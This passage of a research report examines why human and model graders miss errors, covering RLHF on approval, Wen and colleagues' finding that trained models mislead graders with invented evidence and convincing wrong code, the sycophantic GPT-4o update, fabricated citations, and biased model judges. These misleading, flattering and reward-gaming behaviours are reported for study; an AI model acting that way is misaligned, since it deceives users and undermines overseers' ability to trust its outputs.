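With five false claims and five checks, the probability of missing every false claim is 0.4% for a document of 10 claims and 72% for a document of 80. The simulated audits produced almost the same figures, 0.3% and 72.0%. Ten checks would reduce the probability for the longer document to 50%. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one of the five false claims, a grader would have to check 29 of the 80.

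This result assumes that all the added claims are true. If one claim in ten is false at every length, a grader who makes five checks has a 50% chance of missing the single false claim among 10, and a 58% chance of missing all eight among 80. The grader is then almost as likely to notice that the long document is faulty, but finds on average only one sixteenth of its errors, compared with half of those in the short one. Length therefore matters much more when graders have to list every error than when they only have to reject a faulty answer.

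*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that a smaller share of the facts was correct in language models' longer answers, mainly because the models ran out of facts they knew and added speculative details. A grader who checks a few claims at random may be more likely to find an error in a long answer than in a short one, even while missing more errors in total. A study that compares long and short answers without controlling the errors in them cannot separate this effect from any change in the graders' attention.

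Human graders do not choose claims at random either. An experienced grader may first check the figures that are most often wrong, and do better than the formula predicts. Someone who checks only what looks odd will do worse if the false claims look ordinary. Surface cues could therefore matter more in long answers. Even if graders check as many claims as before, they have to leave more unchecked, and they may use the cues to decide which. The simulation cannot test this. It assumes perfect checks, but human graders also misjudge some of the claims they check.

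Two studies of model graders kept the errors the same and changed the amount of material around them. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) asked models to find known errors in scientific papers of up to 140,000 characters, then gave them only the page with the error. With just the page, OpenAI's o3 found 8.5 percentage points more of the errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick found about two points more, and Qwen2.5-VL did no better. The extra material made errors harder to find for some models, but Qwen2.5-VL missed them even with only the page. The comparison used only 36 cases, so o3's gain corresponds to about three errors.

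*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models on 145 verified errors in manuscripts. The models found significantly fewer errors when they received the figures along with the text. Telling the models to verify the content raised the overall catch rate from 12.1% to 22.2%. With this instruction, one of the models, Pixtral-Large, found a quarter of the errors whether or not it had the figures, but the other still did worse with them. Extra material may therefore do less harm when a grader has explicit instructions to check. The study doesn't show how people would respond, but researchers could use the same design with human graders, giving some a whole report and others only the page with the error.

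### Experts and long professional work

The comparisons in GDPval took much longer than those in most grading studies, and the graders were better qualified. Patwardhan and colleagues asked professionals to compare a model's work, such as reports, spreadsheets and slide decks, with another professional's. The human versions took an average of 404 minutes to produce. Graders spent an average of 109 minutes the first time they judged a given task, according to the software that recorded their work.

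OpenAI removed model names from the filenames to keep the comparisons blind, but it left the content unchanged and acknowledges that experts may have recognised some models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Experts who recognised a model could have let their opinion of its company influence their verdict.

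The 71% agreement was calculated by scoring each expert's verdict as 1 for preferring the model, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for preferring the human, then subtracting the difference between two experts' scores from 1. A tie and a preference therefore counted as half an agreement, so 71% is not exactly the share of cases in which two experts reached the same verdict. Two graders who chose at random and never declared a tie would agree 50% of the time.

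If each comparison has a correct verdict, the rate of agreement between experts sets a lower limit on how often they are wrong. Two experts who give opposite verdicts cannot both be right, so at 71% agreement the average expert must be wrong in at least 14.5% of comparisons. This limit doesn't apply if the experts merely differ in taste. Agreement sets no corresponding upper limit. If a spreadsheet contains a wrong formula and nobody inspects the cell, all the graders may prefer that spreadsheet and agree perfectly.

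In a follow-up, other experts judged work by GPT-5 that had lost to the human version. They thought the model's work was better in 23% of the ratings and bad or catastrophic in about 29%. Most often, they found it acceptable but weaker than the human version. The second expert's judgement was no more careful than the first's, so that first figure can't be read as a false-alarm rate. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the 23% roughly matches the usual level of disagreement. They did not report a similar check of the GPT-5 work that had won, where graders would have been most likely to overlook errors.

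Experts explained their choices in writing, and the team sorted the reasons into categories. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not followed the instructions. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, although it was one of the two models with the fewest accuracy errors. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall. Patwardhan and colleagues praise its formatting and slide layout, and they praise GPT-5 for accuracy.

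Black squares appeared in more than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 made, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. When the team told it to inspect its files before submitting them, the black squares disappeared, the share of faulty PowerPoint files fell to 64%, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. The instructions also told the model to check for correctness and avoid wordiness, so better formatting may not account for all five points. Experts could fairly reject files with defects this serious, so GPT-5's losses over formatting do not show that they relied on presentation instead of checking the work.

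The reasons also can't show how many factual errors the experts missed, because experts could cite only the errors they noticed. Each loss went into at most one category, so work with both poor formatting and wrong figures would count only once.

Patwardhan and colleagues report that models did best against humans on tasks of up to two hours and worse on longer ones. The models may have done weaker work on long tasks, or experts may have graded that work differently, and the win rate can't show which. The agreement figures are also hard to interpret. Experts agreed most about the least capable models, whose work was easy to tell from the human version. As models get closer to humans in quality, experts may disagree more even if the tasks are no longer and everyone checks just as carefully.

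The difficulty of the material may also affect agreement between people and model graders. Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models*, compared four models with three instructors on 1,200 student answers. Agreement between models and instructors declined as the commands became more advanced. A command could count as advanced if it was hard to understand or had a large effect on the computer, so the scale does not measure how hard an answer is to check. The study also does not establish whether models, instructors or both made more mistakes at the higher levels.

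### Time and fatigue

Long work leaves graders less time for each claim. Tate and Yang's *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, a comment piece based partly on an industry panel, describes employees who use AI to produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and an expert then needs hours to review and correct it. Some reviewers admit they sometimes have to "let it go" because they can't keep up. This suggests that they pass work they have not fully checked, but the article doesn't count missed errors.

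The experiments with human graders show little about the effect of time alone. In the CSIRO study, the group that missed the most errors was also the fastest, but its members were fast because they read a short explanation instead of an article. With more time, they might have missed just as many errors, since they lacked most of the information they needed. Kabir's programmers all had 20 minutes, so their results do not show how many errors they would have caught with more time. GDPval's experts had much longer, but they had no known set of errors to find. Experiments on models trained with RLHF have also limited graders' time, but they mainly compare models before and after training.

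Fatigue is also easy to confuse with other changes during a session, because graders learn the task, revise their standards and find out which errors to expect. The Aveiro graders and analysts reported an overwhelming cognitive load, but their form and their questions changed between rounds. The CSIRO task took only 17 minutes on average, so we can learn little from it about a day of grading. To isolate fatigue, researchers could place similar errors early and late in a long session and shuffle the order of the answers for each grader. Including some correct answers at both points would show whether tired graders miss more errors or mark fewer answers as wrong overall.

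## Models trained on graders' approval

When a developer uses grades only to compare models, a missed error distorts a score but does not change the model. In RLHF, the grades also shape the next version of the model. If graders tend to overlook errors in confident or polished answers, training favours such answers, and the next version's errors may be harder to catch.

### How a grader's shortcut enters the model

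*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces this process for sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. Graders may prefer answers that affirm their views. The reward model then scores such answers higher, and training makes them more frequent whether or not they are accurate. The same can happen with any surface cue that accompanies approval, such as the assertiveness that Hosking and colleagues found in highly rated answers.

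Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training has this effect. Developers usually penalise a model for moving far from its starting point. If the starting model gives an answer *y* with probability *p*(*y*), and the reward model gives that answer the score *r*(*y*), the best balance between score and penalty is a new model with

p_new(y) proportional to p(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

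A smaller β means a weaker penalty and allows a larger change. Now let *q* be the share of answers with some feature, such as agreeing with the user. At the start of training, *q* changes in proportion to

q(1 − q) × (average score with the feature − average score without it)

Training makes a feature of answers more common if answers with it score higher on average, and rarer if they score lower. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore cautions that RLHF does not always increase sycophancy, because the direction of the change depends on the bias in the comparisons. A feature can also become more common without causing the higher scores. If correct answers tend to sound assertive, training for correctness makes assertive answers more common too.

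The effect on accuracy depends on whether the model can also raise its score by answering correctly. In this invented example, the score is the share of graders who approve of an answer, β is 0.2, and the model starts with an even mix of the answers it can give.

| Kind of answer | Graders who approve | Share of answers, if the model can find the right one | Share of answers, if it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
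| Correct, plain | 80% | 25% → 30% | 0% |
| Correct, persuasive | 90% | 25% → 49% | 0% |
| Wrong, plain | 30% | 25% → 2% | 50% → 12% |
| Wrong, persuasive | 70% | 25% → 18% | 50% → 88% |

Whether or not the model can find the right answer, graders accept 65% of its wrong answers after training, up from 50%, because more of them are persuasive. When the model can find the right answer, wrong answers become so much rarer that graders miss about 13 errors per 100 answers, compared with 25 before training. When it can't, graders miss 65 instead of 50, and approval rises only because the answers are more persuasive.

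### Reading comprehension and programming

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people grade models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Several careful readers without a time limit had established the correct answer, and the other was the most tempting wrong one. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a difficult exercise. The program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for that exercise, which averaged 34.

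The team hired 45 native English speakers for the reading task through Upwork, a website for freelancers. It kept 35 after a trial that removed the least accurate, particularly those who just agreed with the model. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students. Readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. Few people could read that much in three minutes, so readers had to search for the relevant part. Ten students, mostly of computer science or electronic engineering, graded the programs, also after a trial. They had ten minutes for each program, and could run it and write their own tests.

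Graders did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training, and nobody judged the same question twice. They rated their confidence that the output was correct at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Wen and colleagues counted anything above 50% as approval, so 50% ("unsure") counted as a rejection. Graders earned more money for correct verdicts.

The team used Llama 2 for the reading task and DeepSeek-Coder for the programming task, both small models with seven billion parameters. They first trained the models to imitate good examples, then applied RLHF with three different rewards. For one version of the reading task, the reward model learned to imitate people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments. For another, it learned from votes on Chatbot Arena.

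The team lacked enough human grades to build a reward model for programs. In a pilot study, graders wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the collection. This substitute had a correlation of 0.59 with graders' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between graders. The full set of tests had a correlation of only 0.49 with graders' verdicts.

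### More approval without more correct answers

RLHF raised approval in all three experiments but hardly changed how often the outputs were correct. Wen and colleagues use "false positives" to mean wrong outputs that graders accepted, which are missed errors in this report's terms. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published changes.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
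|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Wrong outputs that graders accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Additional wrong outputs accepted, per 100 outputs | 11 | 8 | 14 |
| Additional correct outputs rejected, per 100 outputs | 5 | −1 | 0 |

The calculation assumes that the share of correct outputs stayed the same. Accepting another wrong output raises both the approval rate and the graders' error rate, while rejecting another correct one raises the error rate and lowers the approval rate. The increase in accepted wrong outputs is therefore half the sum of the two changes, and the increase in rejected correct outputs is half the result of subtracting the approval change from the error change. In programming, nearly all the additional mistakes were wrong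 outputs that graders accepted. With the task-specific reward, graders also rejected more correct answers, though some of those rejections were "unsure" verdicts.

The error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing. When half the outputs are correct, a grader whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness is wrong half the time, whether they accept everything, reject everything or toss a coin. A higher rate means graders accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones.

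This conclusion depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. If 78% of the answers had been wrong, someone who accepted 65% of them at random would also have had an error rate of 58.5%. For most of the test, Wen and colleagues sampled equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, then reweighted the results to match the models' usual accuracy. According to a later critique, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), the starting model was right about 52% of the time in the reading task. Training hardly changed this, so the mix was close to even, and graders would probably have done better by reversing their verdicts.

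Before RLHF, the graders who read long passages did little better than guessing, with an error rate of about 41% to 43%. Three minutes was evidently too little time for many of them, so the result shows less about graders who have time to read. After RLHF, error rates rose for 71% of the graders with the task-specific reward, 76% with the Chatbot Arena reward and 90% in programming, so a few gullible graders don't account for the increase. Graders worked at least as hard on the trained model's output. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

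For each reward, the team calculated how often graders accepted wrong outputs, using only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. This rules out the explanation that the trained model failed on questions where mistakes were harder to see. The catch rate fell by 18 to 24 percentage points, although accuracy was almost unchanged. The difference assumed for the invented models A and B can therefore also arise between two versions of the same model.

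### How the wrong outputs became convincing

Before RLHF, many of the model's wrong answers had obvious flaws. One argument in the reading task started by defending one option and ended by defending the other. Invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the chosen answer. After training, the model still invented evidence, but the evidence was more relevant and the arguments were more consistent. A grader who read invented statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing commented that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The trained model also selected real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong option, so checking a quotation against the passage did not always reveal the error.

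Graders of programs often began by looking for familiar mistakes, such as code that reads past the end of a list. The trained model made fewer of these mistakes. Its wrong programs also had fewer functions and more complicated branching, which made them harder to follow, so graders relied more on running tests. In several of the cases Wen and colleagues describe, a wrong program from the trained model passed every test a grader had written, while the starting model's program failed the first one. One of these trained-model programs passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the starting model's program passed 58.3%.

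RLHF removed some real faults, such as contradictory arguments and programs that crash. But graders had been using these faults as signs that an answer was wrong, so they caught fewer errors once the faults disappeared without the answers becoming more accurate.

As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correctness itself and had people grade 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, and graders' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than under the original rewards. In the reading task, this reward did not depend on the quality of the argument, so many explanations were unconvincing and left graders unsure. The control suggests that flaws in the original rewards caused most of the effect.

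### The dispute over the training setup

Chandna and colleagues examined the experiment's code and found that the model had little chance of learning to answer the reading questions correctly. During training, the software cut the passages so short that GPT-4o judged the remaining text to lack enough information in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the passage, so it could score how convincing an argument sounded but could not check it. This closely resembles the invented case in which the model cannot find the right answer and can raise its score only by being persuasive.

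They then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward. With roughly the original setup, the reward score again rose while accuracy fell slightly. When they gave both models the whole passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before choosing, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They then kept the new model and instructions but cut the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the score rose. Access to the whole passage therefore accounts for much of the improvement, but the other changes also mattered.

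The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem. The software cut off roughly a third of the exercise descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that graders found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat this training with the faults corrected.

The original paper's first author told its critics that the reward model was not given the passage because human judges in an earlier study had not seen it either. The critics object that those judges had other sources of information. The original team also regards the flaws in the reward as a deliberate part of the design, because people with little time cannot check a long text either, and says it never trained the models to deceive or explicitly rewarded deception. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment as a study of what a poor reward can do, but a weaker defence of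 the paper's description of its method as a standard RLHF pipeline, because the paper does not mention that the reward model never saw the passages.

The critique does not change the finding that people accepted far more wrong outputs from the trained models, whatever led the models to produce them. But it does mean the experiment cannot show how often ordinary RLHF has this effect, and Chandna and colleagues think the reported size is probably inflated. They did not have people grade their corrected model's outputs, so nobody knows whether its remaining errors were easier or harder to catch.

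A corrected model could be more accurate than the starting model, but each error it makes could be more likely to get past a grader. If 28% of its answers were wrong and graders accepted 70% of those, as they did in the original experiment, they would miss about 20 errors per 100 answers. If the starting model were wrong 51% of the time and graders accepted 47% of its wrong answers, they would miss about 24.

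### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a related problem with a widely used model, GPT-4o, when it released an update in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the standing instructions that accompany each conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

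The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. This feedback is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users may also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and describes the resulting answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

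Before the release, results on OpenAI's internal evaluation sets generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test (a comparison in which different users get different versions) seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at the time. It considered withholding the update because of the testers' impressions but gave more weight to the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

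The A/B test could hardly have corrected the fault in the reward. Such tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, users' preferences between answers and how much people used the product. An answer that won approval by flattering the user would do well both in training and in the test. The expert testers' judgements were closer to a reference judgement, because they compared the behaviour with what OpenAI wanted from the model. Former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, which sets out those aims, already had a section against sycophancy.

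OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests looked good. Its accounts don't give error rates before and after the update, so they don't show whether users missed more factual errors. The feedback also came from users, who may reasonably reward an answer for being pleasant, whereas Wen's graders received more money for judging correctness. Chandna and colleagues make the same distinction, and accept that optimising for user feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in deployed systems.

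### What later studies found

In the reading experiment, the model often lacked the information to answer correctly. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested a case in which the model had it. An assistant in a simulated shop helped users find a product with a particular feature. Users could directly see only the price. The assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or left this unclear. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b claimed that the feature was present, before and after RLHF for immediate user satisfaction.

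| Assistant's information about the feature | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Training made the model claim the feature much more often even when its information contradicted the claim. Liang and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions to estimate the probability the model assigned to the feature being present. They concluded that training had mainly weakened the link between these probabilities and the model's claims, without making the probabilities much less accurate. So training on approval can produce false claims even when the model has the relevant information. But the reward was explicitly for immediate satisfaction, and a language model classified the claims, so the study does not show how many false claims a human grader would have caught.

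Training on approval might also encourage fake references, since a reference looks the same to a grader whether or not it exists. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to twelve versions of openly available models at different stages of training. The fabrication rate was 4.8% for models that had only learned to predict text and 56.7% for those trained further. Asking for citations increased fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in the further-trained models than in the others. A request for an answer of similar length had a smaller effect, so length alone does not explain the increase.

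Naboulsi also trained a program to predict preferences from surface features of the citations, without checking whether the sources existed. It picked the further-trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. A grader who counted references without opening them would presumably choose the same way. Naboulsi describes reward as a possible but unproven cause. The further training included more than RLHF, and models that had learned to follow instructions might invent references simply because a user had asked for some. Establishing whether reward was the cause would require an experiment that changed the reward during training.

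The problem also occurs when models do the grading. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhou (2026) in which a model trained to satisfy a model grader made its wrong answers more convincing but not more accurate. The grader had no known correct answer for comparison. Some of the errors also got past model graders from other families, so a developer who tests the trained model with a different grader may still miss them.

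## The same answers graded by a different procedure

Training a model on graders' approval changes its answers, so a later change in recorded errors may come from the model, the graders or both. When a different procedure grades the same answers, any difference in recorded errors, apart from chance, must come from the grading.

### Translations marked by professionals

WMT is an annual contest for translation programs in which people score the entries. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) regraded news translations from the 2020 contest, ten from English into German and ten from Chinese into English. People had written three of the German translations and two of the English ones, and programs had produced the rest.

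The contest's graders had scored each sentence from 0 to 100. Researchers and translators who saw the original graded the German translations, while crowdworkers graded the English ones by comparing them with a human translation. Freitag and colleagues instead had professional translators mark every error in a sentence, up to five, with the whole article in view. A major error counted for 5 points, a minor one for 1, a small punctuation error for 0.1 and a hopelessly garbled sentence for 25. Freitag's team also had crowdworkers and a separate group of professionals give simple scores from 0 to 6. The table shows how selected translations ranked under each procedure.

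| Translation | Contest | Crowdworkers, 0 to 6 | Professionals, 0 to 6 | Professionals marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| German, human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| German, human P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| German, Tohoku (program) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| English, human A | not scored | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| English, human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| English, VolcTrans (program) | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
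| English, DiDi (program) | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

In both languages, the professionals ranked every human translation above every program's. The contest had placed one human translation last of ten in German and another last of nine in English.

Human P, the German translation that came last, was an existing translation that linguists had reworded as heavily as they could. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers prefer literal translations, which are easier to rate. But the contest's German graders were not crowdworkers, and the crowdworkers ranked human P fifth, so the graders' inexperience can't be the whole explanation. The contest also collected less than one rating for every two German sentences, so human P's ranking may be partly due to chance.

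Comparing the two groups that used the 0-to-6 form isolates the effect of expertise better. For German, the professionals' average score was only 0.15 points below the crowdworkers' for human B, but 1.53 points below for the weakest program. Stricter grading alone would have lowered both scores by similar amounts, so the crowdworkers probably missed many errors in the program's German that the professionals noticed. For English, the drops were much closer, at 0.75 points for the best human translation and 0.94 for the weakest program.

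Nobody had an independent list of the actual errors, so the professionals' marks serve as a reference only because the professionals were more qualified and took more care. The two groups of professionals produced nearly the same rankings using different forms, which makes the rankings more credible. The error totals were less consistent. For English, the strictest professional recorded an average of 6.27 error points per sentence and the most lenient 3.50, although some of the gap may reflect the material, since each graded about half of the articles.

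*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) had already raised doubts about such contests. It re-examined a 2018 claim that a program had matched a professional translator, and questioned the use of crowdworkers and the grading of sentences in isolation, which hides errors that only show across sentences, such as a name translated in two different ways.

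The programs in these studies predate today's language models. Researchers now use the same kind of error marking on language models' output, but graders may still mark different errors. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked 176 and 154 errors in the same summaries. Their totals were similar, but the errors they marked were mostly different. The more generous of two overlap scores was 0.34, where 1 would mean that they had marked the same passages. The overlap between the first person and Google's model Gemma 3 was 0.16.

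### Long summaries, one clause at a time

*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) kept the summaries and the criterion the same but changed how much text a grader judged at once. The criterion was faithfulness, meaning that the source states or clearly implies everything in the summary. Of 44 earlier papers in which people graded long summaries, 37 asked for one judgement on the whole text.

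The team compared two ways of grading 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. The summaries averaged a little over 200 words. Graders either scored the whole summary or decided whether the source supported each clause, in which case the summary's score was the share of supported clauses. Three people graded each summary under each procedure. The table shows the average standard deviation between graders on a 100-point scale.

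| Summaries | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Both procedures ranked the summarisers in the same order, whereas the two kinds of translation grading produced different rankings. Clause-by-clause grading made the scores more consistent, so a researcher needs fewer summaries to detect a difference between two models.

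Averaging alone can produce much of this consistency. Krishna and colleagues estimate that a 24-word summary has two or three clauses, so a 227-word summary would have about 24. Suppose that three graders each accept clauses at random, with an 80% chance for each clause. The standard deviation of a single verdict is then 40 points, but that of the average of 24 verdicts is 40/√24, or about 8. The graders' overall scores would agree about as well as those in the study, even though they had no common view of which clauses were false.

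In a separate test of whether such graders recognise false clauses, Krishna and colleagues altered 50 clauses by swapping a name or inserting a negation, and mixed them with 50 unaltered ones. Graders judged 93% correctly. But nobody graded the same altered summaries as a whole, so the experiment doesn't show how many more errors people catch when they work clause by clause.

Graders took a median of about 41 seconds to check one clause, so a summary with 24 clauses would take roughly a quarter of an hour. Krishna and colleagues calculated that if each grader judged only a random half of the clauses, the summaries would stay in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89 with the full grading), but the standard deviation between graders would rise by 30 to 40%. They warn that partial grading may miss the errors in summaries that have very few, though such summaries were rare in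 2023.

The team also tried highlighting the passages in the source most relevant to each clause. Automatic highlights saved time on the first five clauses, but they did not improve accuracy and made the work slightly slower overall. Most graders said they had to read the whole source anyway. Highlights helped least when a clause was unsupported, because there was no right passage to show.

### Critiques that find bugs and invent them

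A language model can also point out possible errors before a person decides. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to critique computer code. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe them, so that the errors were known. Other contractors then reviewed the code with or without CriticGPT's comments. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per review.

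People working alone reported the fewest real bugs and the fewest imaginary ones. CriticGPT alone reported many more real bugs and more imaginary ones. People who worked with CriticGPT found about as many real bugs as the model did alone, and their rate of invented bugs and trivial complaints was between the other two. These reviewers were given a form that already contained CriticGPT's comments. They often deleted some of the comments but less often added their own, which would explain why the teams improved on the model mainly by removing false alarms.

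The model had an advantage even on bugs that were not chosen to suit it. The contractors who inserted bugs had to check that a model critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this. A second set contained natural bugs that a person had already caught, which favoured human reviewers. On this set, contractors still preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's 62.8% of the time, and preferred a critique by a person working with CriticGPT to one by a person alone 60.4% of the time. These percentages measure preference for the whole critique, not the share of bugs caught.

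McAleese and colleagues took answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first grader had rated "flawless" and had people review those in which CriticGPT reported a problem. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second person regraded answers rated flawless without seeing critiques, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. CriticGPT had thus found many errors that the first graders missed, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable. The 24% refers only to answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which were presumably worse than average, and some reviewers may have believed a false criticism. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) concedes that trainers sometimes mislabelled answers after seeing bugs that the critic had invented.

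McAleese and colleagues measured directly whether critiques helped people reach correct verdicts. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem would pass its tests, and could not run the code. Critiques from an early critic model made no significant difference to how often they chose correctly. The team had sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs, and the critic could not spot the remaining bugs.

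The right balance between catching bugs and raising false alarms depends on how common bugs are. Suppose a critic raises a reviewer's catch rate from 50% to 80% and the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20%. If half of 1,000 programs are faulty, the reviewer catches 150 more faulty programs and wrongly rejects 75 more sound ones. If only a tenth are faulty, the reviewer catches 30 more and wrongly rejects 135 more. As models improve, a low share of faulty programs becomes more likely.

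OpenAI later trained a code reviewer as part of gpt-5-codex that could inspect a whole project and run its code. OpenAI found that these abilities helped the reviewer catch a larger share of bugs and made the bugs it reported more likely to be real. For practical use, the company prioritizes avoiding false alarms over finding every bug, because people stop using tools that are too much trouble. If such a reviewer records few bugs, that is partly a result of this choice.

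Showing people a model's verdict before they form their own can also cause them to miss errors. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites an experiment by Agudo and colleagues (2024) in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually agreed with it, even when it was wrong. Developers who use these approvals to correct the model grader teach it to repeat its own mistakes. *Counsel* (2026), a collection of human judgements on model graders, is limited by its sampling. People checked the errors that model graders reported in the work of AI agents, but they reviewed an agent's work only if a model had flagged at least one error in it. They could therefore identify false alarms, but not the faulty work that every model grader had passed.

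### Changes to the rubric

Researchers often judge a model grader by how well it agrees with people, but that agreement also depends on the rubric, which lists the criteria and describes what each score means. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) used existing human scores for school essays and for language models' answers to instructions, and changed only the model graders' rubric.

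One edited rubric added background information and three example essays, and asked about each criterion in a separate request. For word choice in argumentative essays, it raised GPT-4o's rank correlation with the human graders from 0.452, the figure with separate requests alone, to 0.554. The same edit lowered the correlation for Meta's Llama 3.1 from 0.547 to 0.507. The essays and human scores were the same each time. Across the experiments, examples and added context tended to raise agreement, while complicated criteria tended to lower it. Agreement also tended to fall under a strict rule that counted one essay as better than another only if it was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one.

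Dividing a grading task into parts does not help every grader. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of instructing model graders on essays, biology answers and attempts to make chatbots produce harmful content. A single rubric for the whole answer performed best, reducing the average distance from the expert's score by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline model graders. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria consistently did worse.

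This doesn't contradict Krishna's results. Her team divided the summary into clauses, kept one criterion and measured how closely people agreed with one another, while Dev and colleagues divided the criteria and measured how closely models agreed with an expert.

### Replacing people with model graders

A developer might prefer to let models do all the grading if people miss so many errors, and Dev and colleagues provide some of the best support for this. In several cases, their single-rubric model grader matched or exceeded the accuracy of non-expert people while using less than a thousandth of the time and money. However, the human comparison came from a small pilot, and accuracy meant agreement with scores set by experts. The result favours using models in place of non-experts on similar tasks, but it doesn't show that models can replace experts. Dev and colleagues advise developers to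 check model graders against subject experts before using them.

Model graders also respond to cues that should not matter. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) had six models choose between two answers with invented labels, such as "old (1950)" and "new (2025)", then swapped the labels without changing the answers. On everyday factual questions, GPT-4o picked the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it had the newer date. On creative writing, the shift was 16 points for GPT-4o and 71 for Claude 3 Haiku. When the labels named a supposed author, the models favoured experts over other people, and people over language models.

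The graders rarely mentioned these labels when they explained their choices. On the factual questions, four of the six never mentioned the date. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 mentioned it in 46% and 57% of cases, but the labels still shifted their verdicts by 37 and 32 points. The models' explanations are therefore no better a guide to what influenced them than the explanations Nisbett and Wilson's students gave. However, the researchers asked only for a concise reason, so the graders may have left out minor considerations. A recent date is also arguably relevant to a factual answer that the grader can't check.

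Marioriyad and colleagues had no human graders for comparison, so their study doesn't show that models are more suggestible than people. All six models are also old by 2026 standards. Developers can avoid this weakness by removing names and dates before grading. Length and tone are harder to remove, and model graders have shown a preference for longer answers too.

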